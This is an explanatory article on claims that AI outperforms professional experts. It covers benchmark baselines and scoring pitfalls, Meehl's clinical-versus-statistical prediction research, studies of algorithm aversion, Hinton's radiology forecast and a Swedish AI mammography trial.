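# AI and professional experts: whether machines will outperform them, and how people respond to the claim

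## What it means to outperform an expert

An AI system outperforms an expert when it does some piece of the expert's work better than the expert does, by a stated measure. In the past few years, developers and researchers have made that claim about medicine, law, programming, mathematics and much ordinary office work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes leading systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists do. Three years earlier, no system could do these things reliably. Many professionals and members of the public still reject the claim, or accept it and dislike it. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same words for different claims.

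Most of the systems in question are language models, which learn to answer questions, translate, summarise and write by training on a very large body of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes every few months. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen material, such as one novelist's books. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with one another and sometimes with people.

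### One task, a whole job, all intellectual work

The most modest claim is that AI does better than experts on a bounded task, meaning one with a clear statement and end, and an agreed way of scoring the result. A much stronger claim is that AI does the whole job better, because a job includes things that nobody sets as a test, such as finding out what the client needs, noticing that the question is the wrong one, and answering for the result a year later. An even stronger claim is that AI does better than every human expert at all intellectual work. The usual definition of artificial general intelligence is slightly weaker than that. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but does not specify which humans.

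An AI system could do a job better overall than an expert while doing some parts of it worse, as a good colleague can. It could also do better on every part that anyone has tested and still fail at the job, since the parts that people can easily test are the ones with a clear end.

In AI research, models currently outperform experts at some tasks but not at the whole job. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. AI researchers write a lot of code of that kind, but they also have to decide what is worth measuring, and the models did badly at that. METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's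 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues saw improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

One proposed test of whether AI outperforms researchers covers the whole job. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The test's merit is that it has no list of tasks, so the company has to count everything its researchers do, including work nobody thought to write down. The forecasters expect AI to pass the test in 2027.

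Critics and enthusiasts both conflate the claim that AI outperforms experts at a bounded task with the claim that it outperforms them at all intellectual work. A critic who finds a simple question that a frontier model gets wrong has refuted the broader claim but not the narrower one. An enthusiast who points to an exam score has evidence only for the narrower claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at something basic.

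### Which expert?

The expert baseline is the human performance that researchers compare an AI system with. They may measure average practitioners, the best practitioners, or practitioners using their usual tools, and this choice can by itself determine whether the system outperforms the baseline.

Whether AI outperforms people can depend on whether it is compared with the average person or the best one. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared models and people on tests of creative word association. The leading models matched the average person, but the highest human score (0.8501) was above the highest model score (0.8251). A newspaper could truthfully report from this either that AI equals human creativity or that humans are still more creative. The best human result is not always higher, though. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams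 of people and teams of models proposed solutions to six applied problems. Judges who did not know the source of each solution rated the best AI idea 58% higher than the best human one. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ.

A baseline made from the best of several human attempts is harder to beat than a single expert's attempt. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, at least two of 24 recruited researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task. If two people and one model have exactly the same ability and each makes one attempt, each is equally likely to come top. The model therefore beats the better human on only a third of the tasks, and appears weaker than the people it equals. This matters when interpreting the results of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent builds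 business applications of AI. Its agent trails the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks, but neither side is consistently ahead across all the attempts.

The people in these two tests also worked under different rules. Those in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI programming assistant that ran on the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, so the test compared the model alone with a person using the model. *TasteVal* gave people and AI systems the same coding agent but barred people from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Both rules are defensible. Letting people use AI shows whether a person still adds anything, while barring it shows whether the AI matches what a person can do unaided.

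Whether AI outperforms experts can depend on how much time both are given. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, the top agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. Agents can now finish much longer tasks, so the point at which humans overtake them has surely moved. Even so, the claim that AI beat the experts on RE-Bench would have been true or false depending on the time limit, which headlines leave out.

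Many published comparisons of AI with people don't state how long the people had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, would require developers to report experts' fields and their education or experience, and to use enough experts that one person's poor performance doesn't determine the baseline.

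In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human baseline affect a well-known measure of AI ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR estimates that length mainly from the people who succeeded at the task. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Uncertainty about human performance therefore affects estimates of AI's current ability much more than estimates of how fast it is improving, at least if stronger people did not systematically get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

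### Answer keys, blind comparisons and effects in the world

The simplest way to compare an AI with an expert is to give both the same questions and mark their answers against a key. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, is a standard example. Specialists with PhD-level training scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified themselves, and the best model at the time scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that frontier models had passed the expert range within about a year.

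Grading against an answer key is easy and leaves little room for dispute, provided the key is right. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, have errors in the key. The questions may also have been in a model's training data, a problem known as data contamination, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. A key also covers only what its makers thought to check.

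Software shows how much that last limit can matter. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from public software projects and uses automated tests to check whether a model's patch, its proposed change to the code, solves the problem. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were merely untidy, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

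That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval counts as reaching 50% of the human level. Its researchers caution that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers revise after criticism, and that the newest model in the study dates from 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that this can happen when tests written to validate one particular change are used to judge other solutions.

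For work with no single right answer, such as a legal memo or a short story, researchers use blind comparison, in which judges rate work without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, uses this method. According to the research group Epoch AI, a specialist sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, which gives the model a win, a tie or a loss.

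Ties make the results easy to misread. Suppose that in 100 blind comparisons the AI wins 40, ties 15 and loses 45.

| Way of counting | AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only (the win rate) | 40% | 45% |
| Wins plus ties | 55% | 60% |
| Ties split evenly | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Ties left out | 47.1% | 52.9% |

Suppose experts win 45 of 100 comparisons with a model, the model wins 40, and 15 are ties. The model's developer could truthfully announce that it did as well as or better than experts in 55% of comparisons, even though the experts did as well as or better than the model in 60%. The experts won more often, but their lead could easily be due to chance. If the two sides were equally good, the experts would win an average of 42.5 of the 85 comparisons that had a winner, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Win rate ordinarily means wins alone, but some reports add ties. Epoch AI notes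 that GDPval's public leaderboard shows win rates both with and without ties.

Blind comparison is only as reliable as the judges. The maintainers in METR's study were experienced reviewers, yet they rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had previously accepted. Judges may also reward a confidently written memo that contains a wrong figure if they have no time to check it, and they cannot see whether the memo's author could have defended it to a client.

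The remaining approach is to put the system to use and measure changes in outcomes such as hours, errors, earnings or patients' health. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. METR randomly assigned people to one of two models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because every participant worked with a model, the pilot measures how much more the newer model helps people, but doesn't test whether that model would outperform a person on its own.

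Randomized trials can reveal how people misjudge their own work. In one that used early-2025 tools, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster (cited in Margondai and colleagues). But trials are slow, and the tools in that one were soon out of date. A finding of no effect is also hard to interpret. Records covering 25,000 Danish workers showed no significant change in earnings or hours two years after chatbots arrived, which could mean that the tools were weak, that people used them little or badly, or that employers had not yet reorganized work around them.

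The methods can give very different results for the same period. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores, at 80% reliability, with figures on AI use inside two companies. The benchmark-based lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam concludes that the benchmark charts mislead. A milder reading is that the charts measure tidy tasks, while the companies' figures measure messier ones. This is close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

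### Disbelief, preference and opposition

People who hear that AI outperforms experts may not believe it, may believe it but still want a human to do the work, or may oppose using AI for the work however good it is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* makes a similar distinction between "preference limits", where people value a service because a person provides it, and "moral limits", where a task may call for a human's moral judgment.

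Evidence for one of these responses is not evidence for another. A patient who chooses a doctor over a program they know to be more accurate believes the accuracy figures but still prefers human judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. An illustrator who signs a petition against AI pictures may think the pictures are excellent, and may have signed for that reason. A programmer may distrust every benchmark and still use the tools all day. People also give one response in place of another, because "it doesn't work" is easier to say in public than "I don't want it". The doubt they express may still be correct, and the maintainers' verdict on the test-passing patches is a good reason for some of it.

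Researchers can separate people's reasons for opposing automation by specifying the AI's ability in the question. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations drawn from a list of 940, first with current AI and then with an imagined AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. For the occupations that gained support, the objection had been to performance or price. Another 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, stayed off-limits because respondents found automating them morally repugnant, according to the study's abstract, which *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reprints. The public did not support automating the remaining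 30% or so even with a better and cheaper AI, but did not consider it forbidden either. Some respondents may prefer human company or human work, and some may have found it hard to imagine a machine that does the job better than any person.

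## Statistical formulas against clinical judgment

Formulas that a clerk could work out on paper did part of professionals' work better than they did long before AI could write a legal memo. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practised psychotherapy, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting what a person will do or how a patient will fare. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks over the information, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In statistical prediction, which psychologists also call actuarial or mechanical, a fixed rule turns the information into an answer, and anyone who applies the rule correctly gets the same answer.

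The dispute concerns only how to combine data into a prediction. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, say Meehl's crucial distinction was between this step and how the data are gathered. A formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, just as it can include a test score. In a 1955 address, Meehl said clinicians have abilities that almost nothing else could duplicate, because a clinician is an organism like the client, but he thought straight prediction was a poor way to show them.

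### What the comparisons found

The earliest known comparison of statistical and clinical prediction dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees to count how many of 21 factors were present in each case that experts thought favourable or unfavourable, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions, and they were slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every parolee.

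By 1954 Meehl could find about 20 studies comparing formulas with professionals' judgment. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in all of them. Meehl scored one for the clinicians, but it had a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. One of the most lopsided was a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Its 30-item scale used psychiatrists' own ratings, including speculative ones such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the researcher chose the weights by judgment. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the 56 full remissions, and the psychiatrists 52%. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The therapy staff judged the outcomes, which probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate.

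In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the 136 studies published since the 1920s that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas on health or human behaviour. The studies contained 617 comparisons, on topics including cancer recovery, business failure and football results. Each study had to apply both methods to the same people and give clinicians at least the information that went into the formula; in most studies, clinicians had more. Grove's team also excluded studies in which clinicians could decline hard cases but the formula could not.

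For each study, Grove took the median difference between formulas and clinicians, and counted one as better only if the gap was at least about as large as 60% versus 50% correct. In Grove and Meehl's 1996 tally, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. In the full analysis, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

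In nearly half of the studies, the difference between formula and clinician was too small to matter, so the common summary "formulas beat experts" is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl favor the formula in those cases because it usually costs less, which doesn't make it more accurate. The firmer result is that clinicians rarely won. Grove hoped to find some field where they reliably did, but the eight studies they won had nothing obvious in common. Neither experience nor years of training made a real difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. All of these studies concerned bounded tasks, in which somebody had already decided what to predict and what to record about each person.

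### Why a crude rule can beat a skilled judge

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire that gives a psychiatric patient a profile of 11 scores. Psychologists used it to distinguish psychosis from neurosis, and many believed that the answer lay in the pattern of the whole profile, which only a trained eye could read. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed a rule that uses five of the scores and no pattern at all:

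L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The formula is L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt. L measures a tendency to describe oneself as implausibly virtuous, and the other scales measure paranoia (Pa), schizophrenia (Sc), hysteria (Hy) and obsessive worry (Pt). A higher total indicates that psychosis is more likely. For example, one hypothetical patient has a total of 50 + 70 + 75 − 60 − 65 = 70, and another has a total of 45 + 55 + 60 − 75 − 75 = 10. The formula therefore ranks the first patient as much more likely to be psychotic.

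*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) compared this rule with 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the profiles of 861 patients. The rule's correlation with the patients' actual diagnoses was 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best psychologist reached 0.39 and the typical psychologist 0.28. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics. In three of these groups the best psychologist in the group beat the rule, and in one even the typical psychologist did. But the best psychologist differed from group to group, so a hospital could not have known in advance whom to trust.

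Goldberg then fitted a separate linear equation (a weighted sum of the 11 scores) to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Each equation only imitated one psychologist, yet 25 of the 29 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31 on average, but most of it remained when Goldberg fitted the equations to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

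An imitation can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on Monday and on Thursday, and the random part of the rating can only reduce its accuracy. The imitation keeps the psychologist's usual policy and applies it every time. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

judge's accuracy = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

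Here E is how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnosis (0.46), and G is how closely the judge's usual weighting agrees with that equation (0.68). J is how well a linear equation predicts the judge's own ratings (0.77). C is the accuracy of the part of the ratings that the judge's equation doesn't predict, including any real skill at recognizing patterns (0.08). The imitation follows its own equation perfectly, so its J is 1 and the second term is zero, which leaves 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. For the typical psychologist, multiplying by J lowers that to 0.24, and the second term adds about 0.05.

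So the psychologists did see something that a weighted sum misses, which added about 0.05 to their accuracy, but they lost about 0.07 by applying their own policy inconsistently. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which cancels much of the random variation, raised their accuracy to 0.35, and an imitation of the average was no more accurate. Both results are what one would expect if inconsistency was the problem.

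The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that the exact weights hardly matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how he and Bernard Corrigan replaced the judges' weights with random ones, fixing only whether each factor should count for or against. They tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, and also tried giving every factor the same weight.

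| Prediction | Typical judge | Imitation of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
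| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row is the most quoted result but the weakest evidence. Dawes could compare the admissions committee's ratings with later results for only 23 students. All 23 had been admitted, so their ratings covered a narrow range, which lowers any correlation. The other rows show the same pattern without this problem.

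Equal weighting is easy to do by hand. Dawes imagines one applicant with a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants ranged from about 500 to 800 on the exam and from 3.0 to 4.0 in grades. The first applicant is 83% of the way up the exam range and 30% of the way up the grade range, for a total of 1.13. The second is at 60% and 70%, for a higher total of 1.30. Dawes would use the same approach but scale by the spread of the scores rather than their range. A committee member has to make this trade-off by feel, for hundreds of files. Rough weights do well because different weighted sums of the same factors mostly agree with one another. Even if two factors are unrelated, a total that counts the first double correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double.

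Simple formulas still depend on experts. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, notes that choosing the factors takes expertise. Dawes could have tried to predict marital happiness from rainfall in Nigeria, but he used how often a couple made love minus how often they fought, which worked quite well. The clearest illustration that experts can identify what matters but fail to combine it is a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors examined biopsies, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had virtually no relation to how long patients survived, but an equation that used their recorded observations did predict survival.

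### The clinicians' objections

Most practitioners kept predicting by judgment. Grove and Meehl answered 17 of their objections to using formulas, often sharply. A common objection was that clinicians use both methods, so there is nothing to argue about. But if an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant. Grove and Meehl would allow the school to add the committee's rating to the equation as another factor.

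Clinicians also objected that statistics describe groups, while clinicians treat individuals. Grove and Meehl reply with two examples. In the first, a patient asks how often a recommended operation succeeds, and the physician answers that the patient is unique and not a mere statistic. In the second, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five, and the odds matter even though he will play only once. These replies seem right to the extent that nobody has certain knowledge of the individual case. Grove and Meehl acknowledge, however, that a person belongs to many groups with different death rates, and no formula determines which group to use. Meehl, for example, could be grouped at 75 with white men his age, with only those who had a damaged heart valve, or with only those who had a damaged valve and also walked five miles a day.

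Critics also objected that the studies had tested the wrong clinicians, and that better ones, or the same ones with feedback, would beat the formulas. Goldberg had given judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they still did much worse than a simple equation. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists in the MMPI study beat a formula with equal weights. Dawes recommends that clinicians who claim to be exceptions check by keeping a record of their predictions.

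The claim that clinicians saw patterns was stronger than its critics sometimes allowed. Ganzach (1998) cites Goldberg's own results as evidence that nonlinear rules, in which the meaning of one score depends on another, may add something to a weighted sum. But a formula can include such patterns too, and simple sums can be surprisingly accurate even when the true rule is nonlinear. In one experiment, people learned to value ellipses by size, shape and shade, under a rule that multiplied the three features. After practice with feedback, their estimates correlated at 0.84 with the true values. An equal-weight sum of the features reached 0.97, even though the true rule was not a sum.

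Some practical objections to formulas are valid. A clinician can't use a formula that doesn't exist. Formulas aren't always cheaper. Grove and Meehl put the price of one computerized MMPI report at about $30, when a clinician paid $30 an hour could usually interpret a profile in 10 to 40 minutes. A formula can also go out of date, or fit one hospital and not another. Grove and Meehl answer that a clinician's experience comes from other places and earlier years as well, but they agree that a formula should be retested after a major change, such as one in probation law.

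In his 1954 book, Meehl raised an objection to always following the formula, which is that a rare fact can sometimes decide a case. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would overrule the equation. Each kind of decisive fact is too rare to be included in a formula, but there are many kinds, so together they may affect a good number of cases.

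Grove and Meehl accept the broken-leg example but deny that it generalizes easily. A broken leg and its effect on walking are both certain, whereas a parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems remorseful can't be sure that the remorse is real or what effect it will have. There is also an arithmetical argument against overruling the formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make 100 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so a clinician who was right in most of the 20 would beat the formula overall. The studies show that clinicians rarely do.

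Grove and Meehl themselves point out a gap in that argument. Clinicians sometimes disagree with the formula because they know a special fact about the case, and sometimes because they are inconsistent. Suppose the clinician had a special fact in 5 of the 20 cases and was right in 4 of them, while the other 15 disagreements came from inconsistency and the clinician was right in only 5. The clinician would be right in 9 cases and the formula in 11. But a clinician who overruled the formula only in the 5 special cases would get 3 more cases right than the formula. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether real clinicians could do this. They advised following the formula by default and overruling it only for something as clear as a broken leg.

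Some clinicians found it degrading to treat a person as a number. Grove and Meehl call this objection immoral, because a practitioner who picks the less accurate method for its warmth puts their own feelings ahead of the patient's interests. This is a strong reply to a professional who decides on someone else's behalf, but a much weaker one if the patient knows that human judgment is less accurate and still wants a person to decide.

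Grove and Meehl discuss why practitioners resist formulas only after these replies. They suggest fear of losing work, injured pride, attachment to theories that statistics make unnecessary, and a general dislike of machines that compete with minds. They think poor scientific education matters most, since many practitioners had never heard of the studies. They did not measure any of this, so the list is an informed guess by two people who had been frustrated with their opponents for years.

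### Experiments on refusal

Dawes knew of one hospital that had tried Goldberg's rule, the Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor. The hospital stopped using the rule because it made obvious errors, though neither Dawes nor Goldberg had ever heard of a judge who made fewer errors. A university dean also dismissed the admissions formula. When told that the formula's predictions correlated at about 0.4 with later ratings and the committee's at 0.2, the dean answered that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes suspected that people want the future to be predictable and are offended by a formula because it quantifies how little anyone can foresee.

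Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested the first of these reactions in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Participants earned money for accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do, based on their applications. They chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. Seeing a person make mistakes, often larger ones, put participants off that person much less. Ignorance of the evidence does not easily explain this, because the people with the most evidence in the model's favour were among those who avoided it.

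In a later study, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2018), the same three researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts by a few points. Many more people then chose to use the model, and a very small permitted adjustment worked about as well as a larger one. Hospital clinicians may likewise accept a formula that they can correct slightly, and slight corrections can't do much damage. But such a small cap would rule out the large correction needed in a broken-leg case.

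People don't always start out hostile to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people advice on questions such as the weight of a stranger in a photograph. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The effect shrank when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and it did not extend to experts. National security professionals, who make forecasts in their work, relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

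The two findings fit together fairly well. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of them were only taking advice, which is not threatening. Dietvorst's participants were often deciding whether to let the algorithm make the whole forecast. The clinicians in Meehl's dispute were in a worse position than either group because they were experts, they could see the formula's errors, and the choice was between the formula and themselves.

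Patients also worry that a machine will treat everyone alike and miss what is unique about them. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use or pay for medical care from a machine than from a human, even when told that both were equally accurate. The researchers traced much of this resistance to that worry. People who saw themselves as especially different from others resisted most. Resistance faded when the researchers described the care as tailored to the patient, or when the machine only advised a doctor who made the decision. The worry could be justified for a particular machine, but it also assumes that doctors make good use of what is unique about a patient, and the studies since Meehl give little support for that in prediction tasks. The experiments also predate language models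 that can question a patient at length.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain such results with one theory. Their meta-analysis covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). They propose that people prefer AI to a human only when they both see the AI as more capable than humans at the task and think the task needs no personal treatment. The effect sizes below come from a supplementary analysis that divides tasks at the median rating for each condition. They are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium, and a positive number means that people preferred AI.

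| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | +0.20 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 |
| Lower | Lower | −0.70 |

The positive result is small but fairly stable. It rises to 0.27 without eight outlying results and is 0.23 in the better-conducted half of the studies. The negative result of −0.70 is less stable, because it shrinks to −0.47 without the outliers. Qin and colleagues also tested two rival ways of sorting tasks, by how much logical analysis and how much emotion they involve, but neither predicted when people would prefer AI.

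Results vary widely around these averages. Even where both conditions held, the result in a new setting should fall between −0.26 and +0.66 four times out of five, according to the analysis. If the results follow a bell curve, people would still prefer the human in more than a quarter of such settings. The analysis also mostly compares different tasks in different studies, so other differences between, say, medical decisions and stock forecasts could explain part of the pattern. The newest studies in the analysis date from 2022. Participants were reacting to hiring software, service robots and robo-advisers, and people's views of what AI can do may well have changed since.

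In the secondary results, MIT Sloan reports, people showed more appreciation when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so surveys may overstate how readily people will use AI. Appreciation was also greater in countries with low unemployment. This would fit Grove and Meehl's suspicion about fear for jobs, but countries differ in too many ways for it to be strong evidence. Aversion was stronger where people were better educated and used the internet more. This seems to conflict with their other suspicion, that poor education is the main cause of resistance, though they meant training in science, not schooling in general.

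The Harvard survey of occupations comes closer to an experiment on perceived capability because it varied the AI's described ability while keeping the occupations the same. Qin's account would predict the resulting rise in support for automation. People also want individual attention in the occupations that stayed off-limits, such as therapy, but respondents objected to automating them on moral grounds, which neither of Qin's two conditions covers.

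## Radiologists and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples) would do better than radiologists within five years. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him as adding "It might be ten years", which later accounts usually leave out. His deadline was 2021, or about 2026 at the latest.

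The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the two AI pioneers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, who pays them and how many scans patients will need.

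Hinton had already tried the idea out at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well". Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who works on AI, gave one of the fuller replies in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019). He objected that researchers were testing AI on one disease or a handful, while a catalogue of radiology diagnoses lists nearly 20,000 terms. Radiologists also train to notice rare diseases. They had bought diagnostic software in the 1990s and 2000s, and it had not made them more accurate. Langlotz expected that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". Radiologists had an interest in that conclusion, but Langlotz also held stock options in several AI companies, and anyone could check his arguments.

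Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy*, an excerpt from a 2026 book on AI in healthcare, that the prediction led some medical students to choose other specialties. Interest soon recovered, and the number of American students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024.

Hinton has since corrected the prediction more than once. In a 2025 email to the New York Times, excerpted in New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025), he admitted having spoken too broadly. He wrote that the prediction had been purely about image analysis and was wrong on timing but not direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" and traced it to a former student who did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton took this to be what radiologists do.

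Hinton's new forecasts are not quite consistent. In 2025 he expected a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. By June 2026 he expected AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on image-reading AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make many of the second readings unnecessary. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

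In the AI group, a commercial system scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the AI to find suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach reduced the reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

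Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
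| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They narrowly did so, as the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. A 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but AusDoc treats it as established in its headline.

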